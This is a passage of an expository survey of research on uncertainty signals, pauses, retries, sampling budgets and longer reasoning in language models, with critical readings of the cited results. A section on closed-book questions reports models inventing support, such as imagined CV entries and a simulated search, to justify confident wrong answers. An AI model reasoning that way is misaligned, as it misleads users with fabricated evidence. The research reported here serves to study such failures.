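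### Catch Your Breath

In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combined a token for uncertainty with a pause. They took the idea from studies of reading, which found that people's eyes rest longer on words that are rare or hard to fit into the sentence.

After each token of text, the model can output either a next token or a special "don't know" response. If it outputs "don't know", it receives a pause token as its next input and tries again. It has up to M steps and must produce a next token at the last one. In the main experiments M is four, counting the original token and three pauses.

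Let dᵢ be the probability of "don't know" at step i. The model answers at step i only if it chose "don't know" at every earlier step, so the probability of stopping there is

sᵢ = (1 − dᵢ) · d₁ · d₂ ⋯ dᵢ₋₁

with d_M set to zero. In the general version, the system can also cut the model off early. If ωᵢ is the probability that the system sets its deadline at step i, the factor (1 − dᵢ) becomes ωᵢ + (1 − dᵢ)(ωᵢ₊₁ + … + ω_M).

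Now let tᵢ be the probability that the model's answer at step i is the correct next token, and let γᵢ be a discount, at most 1, that makes late answers worth less. The quantity that training minimizes is

loss = −ln(s₁γ₁t₁ + s₂γ₂t₂ + … + s_Mγ_Mt_M)

The sum in brackets is the expected discounted accuracy. Suppose there are two steps and no discount, and the model would be right with probability 0.3 immediately and 0.7 after a pause. If it says "don't know" with probability 0.8, its expected accuracy is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, and the loss is 0.48. Raising the "don't know" probability to 0.9 increases expected accuracy to 0.66 and reduces the loss to 0.42, so training raises that probability. Training would lower it if the two accuracies were swapped.

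If the accuracy is 0.3 at both steps, pausing doesn't change the expected accuracy, so any discount makes it better to answer immediately. Despite its name, the "don't know" output is therefore a prediction that another step will help. This is the main difference from the token that Cohen and colleagues trained. Their training encourages a model to decline when it lacks a fact that more computation can't supply. In that situation, *Catch Your Breath* gives the model no reason to pause and no way to decline, so it will guess.

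The probability of "don't know" only moderately predicts how much the probability of the correct token rises at the next step. Galashov and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.27 for the first three steps, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ordering and 0 no relation.

Starting from an existing model causes a problem because the model has never produced "don't know" and gives it almost no probability. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem with their smallest models. Galashov and colleagues avoided it by adjusting the outputs so that "don't know" starts training with a high probability, as if it were the right response 90% of the time.

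### Gains in predicting the next token

The main test was how well the models predict web text, measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten on average (as a geometric mean), and lower is better. The comparison that matters most is with ordinary pause training, which uses the same pauses but always waits for the last one before reading the model's output. These are the results after fine-tuning two of Google's open models:

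| | Gemma3-4B | Gemma1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.67 | 12.17 |
| No pauses, four times as much training text | 10.69 | 11.95 |
| Ordinary pause training, three pauses | 10.36 | 11.98 |
| *Catch Your Breath*, one pause | 10.35 | 11.87 |
| *Catch Your Breath*, three pauses | 10.13 | 11.66 |

With the new loss, one pause does at least as well as three with ordinary training. The differences are consistent but small. For the larger model, going from no pauses to three raises the average probability of the correct token from 9.4% to 9.9%. Training the smaller model from scratch gives a somewhat bigger advantage, with a perplexity of 12.05, compared with 12.50 for ordinary pause training and 12.89 for no pauses.

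Galashov and colleagues also estimate that a model without pauses needs three times as much training text to match the new method, and that one with ordinary pause training needs twice as much. I would not read much into the exact ratios, since the table shows that even with four times as much text, the smaller model still fell short of the new method and the larger one did not improve.

The advantage seems to come from choosing when to answer. When the researchers forced the model to stop early at random, its perplexity got much worse. With no discount, the model did not use every available pause, even though the loss did not penalize pausing. A discount of 1% per step made it answer noticeably sooner but slightly raised its perplexity. Two other variants, which pushed the model toward a preset pattern of stopping times, did worse than the plain version.

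On standard tests, most of the benefit came from having pauses at all:

| Gemma3-4B, accuracy | No pauses | Ordinary pause training | *Catch Your Breath* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 24.7% | 24.7% | 27.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 47.6% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

The HellaSwag figures are weak evidence, because guessing among its four options would give 25%. On GSM8K, pauses added 5.6 points and the new loss added another 0.7, a statistically significant difference over ten training runs. Goyal and colleagues saw a drop on the same test with models that, like these, had no pauses in their original pretraining. The results may differ because Galashov and colleagues first trained their models on 6.4 million sequences of web text with pauses after every token, which amounts to a short second pretraining.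 This training may also explain why such dense pauses did no harm here, while a pause after every word did a lot of harm in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

### Where the pauses fall

The model rarely requests a pause after "wasn" or "didn", where the rest of the word is obvious, or after "according", which "to" nearly always follows. It requests many pauses after plural nouns such as "patients", "students" and "challenges", where the sentence could continue in many ways. The number varies after "won" because the token may be a complete verb or the beginning of "won't".

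This pattern makes sense for predicting text but is less obviously useful for preventing factual errors. Dates and quantities often carry a risk of error that an open choice of wording does not. In one sample that Galashov and colleagues examined, the model did not slow down for a string of digits.

### A delay that does not vary

In all the reported tests, the system inserts the maximum number of pauses after every token in both the question and the answer, whether or not the model requests them. The "don't know" probabilities only determine which of the four positions supplies the next token. The model therefore does the same amount of computation after "wasn" as after "patients".

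Unused pauses add little or no waiting time, because the system can process them in parallel with the token they follow. Galashov and colleagues therefore argue that these pauses add no overhead, but they still require computation. Four positions take roughly four times as much arithmetic as one, and they fill the model's context, the limited span of text it can work with, four times as fast. The paper describes a version that would insert pauses only on request, and leaves it for future research.

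The tests also cover only Gemma models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Perplexity is a poor measure of factual error because it averages over every token, including commas and function words, while a single wrong name can make an answer false. MMLU comes closest to measuring factual errors. The model answers every question on it, and its wrong-answer rate fell from 50.8% without pauses to 47.3% with ordinary pause training and 46.0% with the new loss.

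## Second attempts on uncertain questions

A model can finish its answer without pausing between words, then try the whole question again if a check finds the answer uncertain. Developers can add this to an existing model without retraining it. The extra attempt can use the same model, a slower one, or a vote over a few more samples.

### Asking the same model again

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, tested the simplest version on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The questions were the 12,032 of MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of the MMLU exam with ten options per question. The procedure has four steps:

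1. The model writes out its working and an option letter, at temperature 0.
2. A program reads the probabilities of the letters A to J, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes their entropy and the top probability.
3. If the entropy is at most 0.8 nats and the top probability is at least 0.6, the program accepts the answer.
4. Otherwise the model gets the question again, along with its previous output and a note that this output had high entropy. The note tells it to discard the answer and work from first principles. The second answer is final.

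The prompt never reveals whether the first answer was right.

| | Questions | Right on first pass | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,685 | 89.11% | 89.11% |
| Re-asked | 7,347 | 42.62% | 80.79% |
| All | 12,032 | 60.72% | 84.03% |

The second attempts corrected 2,912 answers and spoiled 107. Since the model never declines to answer, the wrong-answer rate fell from 39% to 16%. The answers accepted without a second attempt still included 510 mistakes, about one in nine of all first-pass errors. When Sun re-asked every question, accuracy reached 84.35%, a net gain of only about 38 right answers over re-asking just the uncertain ones. A second attempt apparently leaves most of the confident mistakes uncorrected.

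### Signs of a faulty first pass

A 23-point gain from asking again is large enough that the first pass needs checking. DeepSeek-V3.2's first-pass accuracy was 14% in history and 16% in law, where random guessing would give 10%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an older and much smaller model, scored 57% and 40% on those subjects in the reference results that Sun reprints. DeepSeek-V3.2 also got 91% on ordinary MMLU in a single pass, and 75% in engineering, where answering hastily should lower accuracy more than in history.

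The subjects fall into two groups:

| | Questions | First pass | After re-asking | Net answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, chemistry, engineering, health, physics, "other" | 5,931 | 78.1% | 84.6% | 389 |
| The eight remaining subjects | 6,101 | 43.8% | 83.4% | 2,416 |

Subjects with suspiciously low first-attempt scores accounted for 86% of the gain. In the other subjects, asking again added between six and seven points.

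DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), gives an MMLU-Pro score of 85.0% in thinking mode. The closest match in Sun's tests is the reasoning version of the model, which scored only 76.0% on its first pass, possibly because the limit of 4,000 tokens per response cut off long reasoning traces. The official figure doesn't show what the ordinary mode should score, but a final accuracy of 84% looks more like a return to normal performance than an improvement on it.

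The recorded probabilities are also strange. For right answers, the mean entropy and the mean negative log-likelihood (−ln of the probability on the correct option) are both 0.844456, and their standard deviations also match to six decimals. The mean Brier score and the mean top probability add up to exactly 1.

Sun's Brier score adds the squared errors over all ten options, so for a right answer with top probability m it equals 1 − 2m + Σpᵢ². This equals 1 − m only if Σpᵢ² = m. Since no pᵢ is larger than m, the sum can't exceed m, and it reaches m only if all the options with nonzero probability are equally likely. The averages can therefore match only if the recorded distribution was an even split among some number n of options for practically every question.

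A language model is unlikely to produce thousands of perfectly even splits. Presumably the program was counting candidate letters instead of using their probabilities. When probability is split evenly among n letters, the entropy is ln n and the top probability is 1/n, so the two triggers measure the same thing.

This also explains the results of a test with 16 pairs of thresholds, which produced only three re-ask rates: 76.31%, 61.06% and 52.80%. Those are the rates for re-asking when n is at least 2, 3 or 4, and this rule predicts the right rate for all 16 pairs. The thresholds given for the main run, 0.8 and 0.6, should have led to re-asking 76.31% of questions, but the actual rate was 61.06%. That is the rate for thresholds of 1.3 and 0.4, which Sun elsewhere gives for the main experiment. Final accuracy in runs with this rate ranged from 84.03% to 84.25%, so the extra 0.32 points from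 re-asking every question are not much larger than the variation between runs.

Many first responses may not have contained an answer in the form the program expected, which would fit all of this. The program would then have marked them wrong and recorded several candidate letters, and the second attempt would mostly have fixed the format.

To test whether the wording of the second prompt explains the gain, Sun used that prompt without a first attempt. Accuracy fell below the baseline, but the prompt refers to a previous output that did not exist, which could easily have confused the model. Re-asking every question worked at least as well as re-asking only the uncertain ones, so the gain cannot depend on that selection. A more useful control, which Sun lists as future work, would show the model its previous answer without mentioning entropy.

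Elsewhere the gains were much smaller:

| | Re-asked | First pass | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 21.0% | 75.99% | 78.70% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.5% | 76.37% | 77.25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.2% | 81.44% | 82.58% |

On ordinary MMLU, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 91.13% to 91.18%, a net gain of seven answers in 14,042. Sun suggests that the Qwen models may have seen MMLU-Pro during training or may have had less room to improve. The trigger also worked poorly on the smaller Qwen model, which had initially answered 73% of the selected questions correctly, compared with about 80% of the rest. When the first pass is working properly, a second seems more likely to add one to three points than 23.

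### Releasing or suppressing a fast answer

An uncertain first answer justifies a second attempt only if the second is likely to be better. On a hard question both may be wrong, and a second attempt can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When to Think Deeply*, He and Feng (2026) trained a controller to predict whether a second attempt would improve on the first.

Their system, IDPR, combines two models with 7 billion parameters each. The fast one, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes only a final answer, about five tokens long. The slow one, OpenR1-Distill-7B, writes a reasoning trace. The controller is a small network that reads the question, the fast answer and a set of measurements. These include the average log probability of the answer's tokens, the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens, whether a program can parse the answer, and signs of repetition or truncation. It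 then computes

S = ΔQ − λC

where ΔQ is the predicted gain in quality from the slow answer, C its predicted cost in tokens (on a log scale) and λ the price of that cost. If S reaches a threshold, the system suppresses the fast answer and calls the slow model. Otherwise it releases the fast answer. The cost of the fast answer drops out because the system has already paid it.

To get training data, He and Feng ran both models on the same problems and graded the results against known answers. The target for ΔQ is positive when only the slow answer is right, negative when only the fast one is, and zero when both are right or both wrong, with an adjustment for answers that a program can't parse. This requires no human labels. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 2,000 problems within a limit on calls to the slow model, then tested the system on 5,000 others. Half came from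 GSM8K and half from a set of harder problems.

The fast model alone got 47.90% right. The controller sent 410 problems (8.2%) to the slow model, which raised accuracy to 48.92%. For comparison, He and Feng also chose 410 problems in simpler ways. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| How the 410 problems were chosen | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
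| At random | 55 | 112 | −57 |
| Smallest gap between top two tokens | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| Lowest average log probability | 87 | 71 | +16 |
| Trained controller | 111 | 60 | +51 |

On the harder problems, the controller raised accuracy from 35.60% to 36.88%, while choosing by log probability lowered it slightly. The two did about equally well on GSM8K.

The loss from random selection points to a weakness in the test. The fast model gets about 48% of problems right, so to lose 57 correct answers out of 410, the slow model must have been right on only about 34%. It is unusual for a reasoning model to do worse than one that writes five tokens, and the cause may be traces that ended without a usable answer. He and Feng report no score for using the slow model on every problem. Their result shows that a controller can choose well when the slow model is worse on average, but a better slow model might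 make the choice unnecessary.

The improvement also increased the average answer from 5 tokens to 519, or roughly 6,300 tokens for each slow call. On the researchers' utility score, which penalizes token use, releasing every fast answer scored higher than using the controller (0.479 compared with 0.473).

IBM's SOFAI ("Slow and Fast AI") has a similar structure. Brodsky writes in the IBM article *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* that a fast solver, such as a language model, always goes first. A "metacognition" module then decides whether the answer is good enough for the stakes. If not, the module can ask the fast solver to revise its answer using feedback, or pass the problem to a slow solver, often one that follows symbolic rules. Francesca Rossi of IBM says one or two rounds of feedback are often enough.

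*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a version called SOFAI-LM on DebugBench, a set of faulty programs to repair. The fast and slow solvers were both IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, with thinking switched on only for the slow one. Together they had more than twice the success rate of the slow solver alone and were faster on average. Debugging suits this design because automatic tests can run the repaired code and show what still fails.

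### Moving samples to questions where answers disagree

When a system takes a vote among several samples, it can vary the number of samples for each question. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) fixes the total for a batch of questions and divides it according to how much the first answers to each question disagree. With four questions and 16 samples, an equal split would give each question four. Nguyen's method first draws two for each. If the two answers agree on two of the questions, those get no more, and the other two questions get four more each, for a total of six. All the samples count in the final vote, so measuring disagreement requires no extra computation.

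The method comes from a formula for the value of one more sample. If a single sample is right with probability p, at least one of m samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, and one more sample raises this by

p(1 − p)ᵐ

The algorithm gives each remaining sample to the question where this increase is largest. It estimates p from the entropy of the first answers. Two answers can only agree or disagree, so the calculation reduces to the simple rule in the example. Nguyen tried larger first rounds on one model, but a first round of two samples gave the biggest gain for budgets of up to 12 samples per question.

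The main experiment used five models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and five sets of math and logic questions, with an average of four samples per question. These are averages over all the models and question sets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample per question | 54.7% |
| Four samples per question | 57.1% |
| More samples for questions the model calls hard | 56.1% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 58.8% |
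| More samples where the first two disagree | 59.4% |

Increasing the number of samples per question from one to four added 2.4 points, and shifting the same total number of samples toward questions where the answers disagreed added another 2.3. Allocating samples according to the model's own judgment of which questions were hard did worse than treating all questions equally. The older Adaptive-Consistency method draws samples one at a time and stops when the leading answer seems unlikely to change. It did slightly better than Nguyen's method on the two largest models, but it cannot guarantee the total number of samples in advance.

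The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With 16 samples per question, no model had a significant gain on any set, because most questions already had enough samples. The advantage is also smaller on very hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 5.6 samples on the hardest level of a set of competition problems, which raised accuracy from 47.5% to 48.8%. One level down, an average of 4.2 samples raised it from 64.3% to 66.7%. Nguyen explains that on the hardest problems the right answer often doesn't appear in any sample. The method can also miss a repeated mistake, since sampling ends after two identical answers, even if they are wrong.

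A majority vote can switch from a right answer to a wrong one even as agreement grows. Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026), in *AERA*, tracked the majority answers to GPQA Diamond questions as the number of responses doubled from 4 up to 64. In 792 such steps, 486 wrong answers stayed wrong, 42 wrong answers became right, and 14 right answers became wrong. The majority grew in 6 of those last 14 steps.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the pattern of responses so far, whether a wrong answer will become right if sampling continues. Sampling stops when a recovery seems unlikely. On 300 GSM8K questions, this method reached 92.6% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for a system that drew 128 responses for every question, and used 96% fewer tokens. That is about five responses per question, and the minimum was four, so the network evidently stopped sampling at the first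 opportunity in most cases. A fixed limit of four would have saved about as much, so this test can't show how well the network identifies the questions that need more.

### Questions that are not worth another attempt

The formula for the value of one more sample implies that the hardest questions should not always get the most attempts. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, examines how much this matters. Here is the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that at least one attempt is right:

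| Chance that one attempt is right | Value of the 5th attempt | Value of the 51st attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 8.2 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.01 | almost 0 |

When the budget is small, extra attempts help most on questions of medium difficulty. An extra attempt is best used on a hard question only after the easier ones have had many. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among questions and found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest questions the most attempts and have no rule for giving up.

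To measure the cost of such rules, Bae used published collections of samples, many with 10,000 per problem, and an average budget of 16 attempts. The table shows how much a perfect division could gain over an equal one, and how much of this the best published rule achieved:

| Problems and model | Chance that one attempt is right | Largest possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
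| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

The rules had access to the true success rates, which no deployed system would know. Their performance depended on difficulty relative to the budget. When the average success rate times the number of attempts was 4 or more, the best rule achieved at least half of the possible gain, but when that product was 1.5 or less, the best rule achieved at most 13%.

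Bae does not count Nguyen's method among the mistaken ones, because it bases extra sampling on the value of the next sample. But two samples can't distinguish a question the model gets right half the time from one it gets right 2% of the time. The samples can disagree on either question, and both questions then receive the same number of extra samples. This probably contributes to the small gains on the hardest competition problems.

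Better information about each question can help a great deal. In one of Bae's tests, a perfect checker stopped work on each problem as soon as an attempt succeeded. Pythia-1.4B solved 14% of the MATH set with an average of 16 attempts when it took the unsolved problems in turn, and 27% when the system also knew how often a related model had solved each problem in the past. Without such records, no policy did noticeably better than taking the problems in turn.

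A new question from a user has no past results to consult, and difficulty ratings were a poor substitute for them. Bae had Gemini and Claude rate the problems from their text alone. The ratings had rank correlations of about 0.8 with the results of Llama-3-70B, but only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the Pythia models. Using the ratings raised the share of problems the Pythia models solved by at most 1.7 percentage points.

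These figures also count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so a system still needs a way to pick out the right attempt. Unit tests can do that for code. For a science question, a system might use a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Bae tested nine reward models on GPQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B gets right less than 20% of the time. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, which is no better than chance. On hard MATH500 problems, the best reached 0.76 and the next best 0.60.

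On GPQA questions with a success rate below 30%, a perfect checker found right answers to 23% with an average of two attempts. With the reward models Bae tried instead, the figure was 1% or less, mostly because they rejected nearly all the right answers. Even when extra attempts produce a right answer to a hard science question, the system may be unable to identify it.

### Branching inside a reasoning trace

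Starting again from the beginning repeats the parts of a trace that went well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLook*, try to avoid this by branching only where the model becomes uncertain. Their program divides the trace into segments of equal length and scores each by the model's token probabilities. If a segment has the lowest score of the last eight, the program discards it and samples 64 continuations. It extends each a little further, ranks them by their average confidence over that stretch, and keeps some of the best. The top one becomes the main trace, which can branch once more. The model finishes the others, and the program chooses the answer by a vote across all the completed traces.

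Yang and colleagues compared DeepLook with DeepConf-low, which samples many full traces and filters out those with low confidence. They used four open models and four math competitions of 30 problems each. DeepLook matched or exceeded DeepConf-low's accuracy in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and competition, with 87% fewer tokens on average. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the researchers claim only that DeepLook saves tokens. It still requires far more computation than generating a single answer. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-8B with DeepLook generated about as much text as 17 full traces, and its accuracy rose from 83% with one trace to 93%.

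It is less clear that the uncertain points are the right places to branch. Wrong traces from Qwen3-32B had about twice as many uncertain segments as right ones (11.6 compared with 5.7), and the first appeared earlier. But hard problems could produce both more uncertainty and more mistakes, as in the comparison of traces by Zhou and colleagues. The trigger is also easy to set off, since one segment in eight would be the lowest of its group by chance. A long trace will therefore probably use both of its branchings early, whether or not it is going wrong. Branching at these points and picking a continuation at random raised accuracy by 4.9 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.1 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, so much of the benefit evidently comes from ranking the continuations and voting.

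DeepLook did not improve accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 64.6% with DeepLook and 71.7% with DeepConf-low, while Qwen3-32B got 72.7% and 73.0%. Yang and colleagues found that a made-up fact can lead to a perfectly consistent continuation, which then receives a high score because internal confidence helps locate unstable reasoning but doesn't detect false statements.

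### Selecting questions or treating them all alike

Re-asking selected questions can be more accurate than re-asking all of them only if the skipped attempts would have spoiled more answers than they corrected. This was the case in He and Feng, whose slow model was worse on average than the fast one. In Sun, selection only saved computation, with 19% fewer calls than a system that asked every question twice.

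Making one careful call per question, with no hasty first attempt, is a more demanding baseline. DeepSeek's own score of 85.0% in thinking mode suggests that this would have done at least as well as Sun's two-step procedure. But a careful attempt can take many more tokens than a hasty one, so retrying only the uncertain questions may still use fewer tokens overall if most of the fast answers are good enough to keep.

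Selection is more likely to raise accuracy when total computation is fixed, because the computation saved on easy questions goes to the others. Nguyen's gain of 2.3 points came under this condition. Such a gain requires a total small enough that some questions get too few samples, and enough questions that the model answers correctly in some samples but not yet in most. There is little to gain if nearly every question is easy, or if most are too hard for extra samples to help.

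With larger budgets, the benefit is mainly a saving in computation. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, Liang and Kawaguchi (2026) trained a controller that starts with four candidate answers. At each step it can return the answer that a verifier (a model that scores answers) scores highest, return the most common answer, or sample more, up to 48. It used 45% less computation than taking a vote among 48 samples for every problem. Both methods got 82.4% of the MATH set right, but on the harder problems of AIME 2025 the controller got 62.8% and the full vote 64.6%.

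## Why more thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Retries and extra samples raised accuracy mainly on math, logic and code problems, where the question contains what a model needs to work out the answer. But if a model is asked what year a scholar won an award and did not store that fact during training, it cannot derive the year from the question, however long it reasons.

### Fourteen models on closed-book questions

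*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, National University of Singapore, 2025) tests whether longer thinking helps with questions like this. It uses three closed-book tests. The first is a sample of 800 SimpleQA questions. The second, FACTS Parametric (600 questions), covers things people look up, such as the highest hockey stadium in India. The third, FRAMES (824 questions), requires the model to combine facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died.

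They lengthened the thinking in three ways, depending on what each model allows:

| Method | Models | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Grok-3 mini | Low, medium, high (Grok: low and high) |
| Thinking budget | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 256 to 2,048 tokens (Claude: 1,024 to 4,096) |
| Budget forcing | Three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | "Wait" added 0 to 12 times |

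The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions under this instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two. They also told Claude to use its whole budget.

More reasoning barely changed most models' accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort but scored about the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. The two Gemini models improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, mostly because they had run out of tokens in the middle of their reasoning at the smallest budgets. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens added nothing on that test.

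Wrong answers moved much more, usually upward:

| Model | Change in wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA with longer thinking |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

As its thinking grew tenfold, GPT-5 got a few more questions right, but at most about three more per hundred, while its wrong answers rose by nine per hundred. We can infer the limit of about three because its F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy among answered questions, stayed near 52%.

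### Questions the models had declined

If accuracy is flat and wrong answers rise by 25 points, the share of questions the model declines must fall by about 25 points. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by looking at individual questions. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort. On the other two tests, the figure was over 85%. These percentages would be high in any case, because a model that gets few questions right has few right answers that could become wrong, so the totals are better evidence.

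Conversely, where errors fell, it was mostly because the models declined to answer. Grok-3 mini declined 93.1% of the SimpleQA questions it stopped getting wrong and answered the rest correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 88.8% of its own.

The instruction to decline when unsure affects how many errors models make, but it doesn't explain how errors change with more thinking. GPT-5 mini, which never got that instruction, declined 37% of SimpleQA questions at low effort, and its wrong answers still rose with more effort. When the researchers removed the instruction for four other models, more thinking didn't steadily reduce their errors. Qwen3-8B got more than 90% of questions wrong, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash got more than 70% wrong.

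If a model declines almost nothing to begin with, longer thinking has few declined questions to turn into errors. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) includes such a case, a test of the larger gpt-oss-120B on about 125,000 facts in Arabic:

| Effort | Right | Wrong | Declined | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% | 82 |
| Medium | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% | 370 |
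| High | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% | 1,499 |

Here wrong answers fell as effort increased, but each additional right answer took about 7,800 extra tokens going from low to medium effort and about 51,000 going from medium to high. Almost all the extra tokens went to questions about facts the model did not have. The high-effort figures are probably too favorable, because the comparison leaves out the roughly one in six questions for which high effort produced no valid result.

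Voting among samples had the opposite effect to longer thinking. Zhao and colleagues drew up to 15 answers per question from five models, and all five gave fewer wrong answers than with a single sample. The rate of wrong answers fell by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, while accuracy mostly stayed the same. On SimpleQA, the models declined to answer between 56% and 97% of the questions they no longer got wrong. Presumably a model that is guessing gives a different answer each time, while its "I don't know" responses all match and so win the vote.

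### How a guess hardens

The reasoning traces give some idea of how a model comes to answer a question it would otherwise decline. One SimpleQA question asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer.

At high effort, the model began just as uncertainly, considering 2008, 2004 and 2005. It then wrote that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005. Next it "recalled" reading a sentence that announced the award in that year, and then the official list of 2005 Fellows with his name on it. It had no search tool and no copy of the CV. Each time it returned to the instruction to answer only when sure, it wrote another piece of support. It then wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005. The reference answer is 1993. Early on, the model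 had also made up the claim that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked the amount of a bond set in Florida in 2006. With 256 tokens, it ran out and declined to answer. With 512, it described a "mental simulation" of a search in which several news organizations gave the figure as $2 million, but the bond was actually $3,000.

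Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias in such traces. They also found that on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through its traces at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, which is true as a share of the trace, but the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared roughly three times later in tokens. The percentage fell because the amount of text after the wrong answer first appeared grew by an even larger factor.

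That text could in principle correct the guess. On a FRAMES question about a video game, gpt-oss-20b started from a wrong release year, 2024, and settled on a game from 2014 with an invented villain. Late in the trace it generated the correct years, 2022 and 2012, but did not use them and kept its answer. A few traces can't establish that the invented support causes the errors, because the model might have settled on an answer for other reasons and used the rest of the trace to justify it.

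### The limit set by stored information

Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit that no amount of thinking can exceed. They start from what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where each question has a fixed set of equally likely answers and the answer to one question gives no information about another. Birthdays are a close example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors even from a model trained on text with no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

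Let A be the right answer to a question, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while working on the question, and R its final response. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero when X and A are independent.

First, T depends on A only through M. The system chooses each prompt from the question and the text so far, and M generates each response, with neither step using A directly. Once M is fixed, knowing A would not change the probability of any transcript, so I(A; T | M) = 0.

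The information that M and T carry together can be split up in two ways:

I(A; M) + I(A; T | M) = I(A; T) + I(A; M | T)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right can't be negative, so I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M). The same argument applies to R, which the system computes from T. Together they give

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

This is the data-processing inequality, the result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. It holds however long T is, and it also applies to votes among many samples and to systems that read token probabilities, because these too draw only on M.

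Fano's inequality converts the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are m equally likely candidates and the response is wrong with probability P. For someone who has seen R, two things about A remain uncertain. One is whether R is right, which contributes at most ln 2. The other is which candidate is right if R is wrong, which contributes at most ln m and matters only a fraction P of the time. So the remaining uncertainty is at most ln 2 + P ln m. It also equals ln m − I(A; R), because the uncertainty started at ln m. Rearranging, and replacing I(A; R) with the larger I(A; M), gives

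P ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + ln 2) / ln m

For a birthday, m is 366 and ln m is 5.90. If the model has stored nothing about the date, I(A; M) is zero and the bound is 1 − 0.69/5.90, or 88%. The true error rate is 99.7% if all 366 dates are equally likely. Most of the gap comes from the ln 2, which overstates the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when the answer is almost certainly wrong. Using the actual uncertainty raises the bound to 99.3%.

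The bound gets looser when the model knows something:

| What the model has stored | Lower bound on errors | Lowest error rate possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 99.7% |
| The month of birth | 46% | 96.7% |
| The full date | None | 0% |

With only two candidate answers, as in a true-or-false question, the bound is zero even if the model has stored nothing, although guessing is wrong half the time. The bound also assumes that all candidates are equally likely. If one answer is far more common than the others, a model can often be right by naming it.

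### What the theorem does not show

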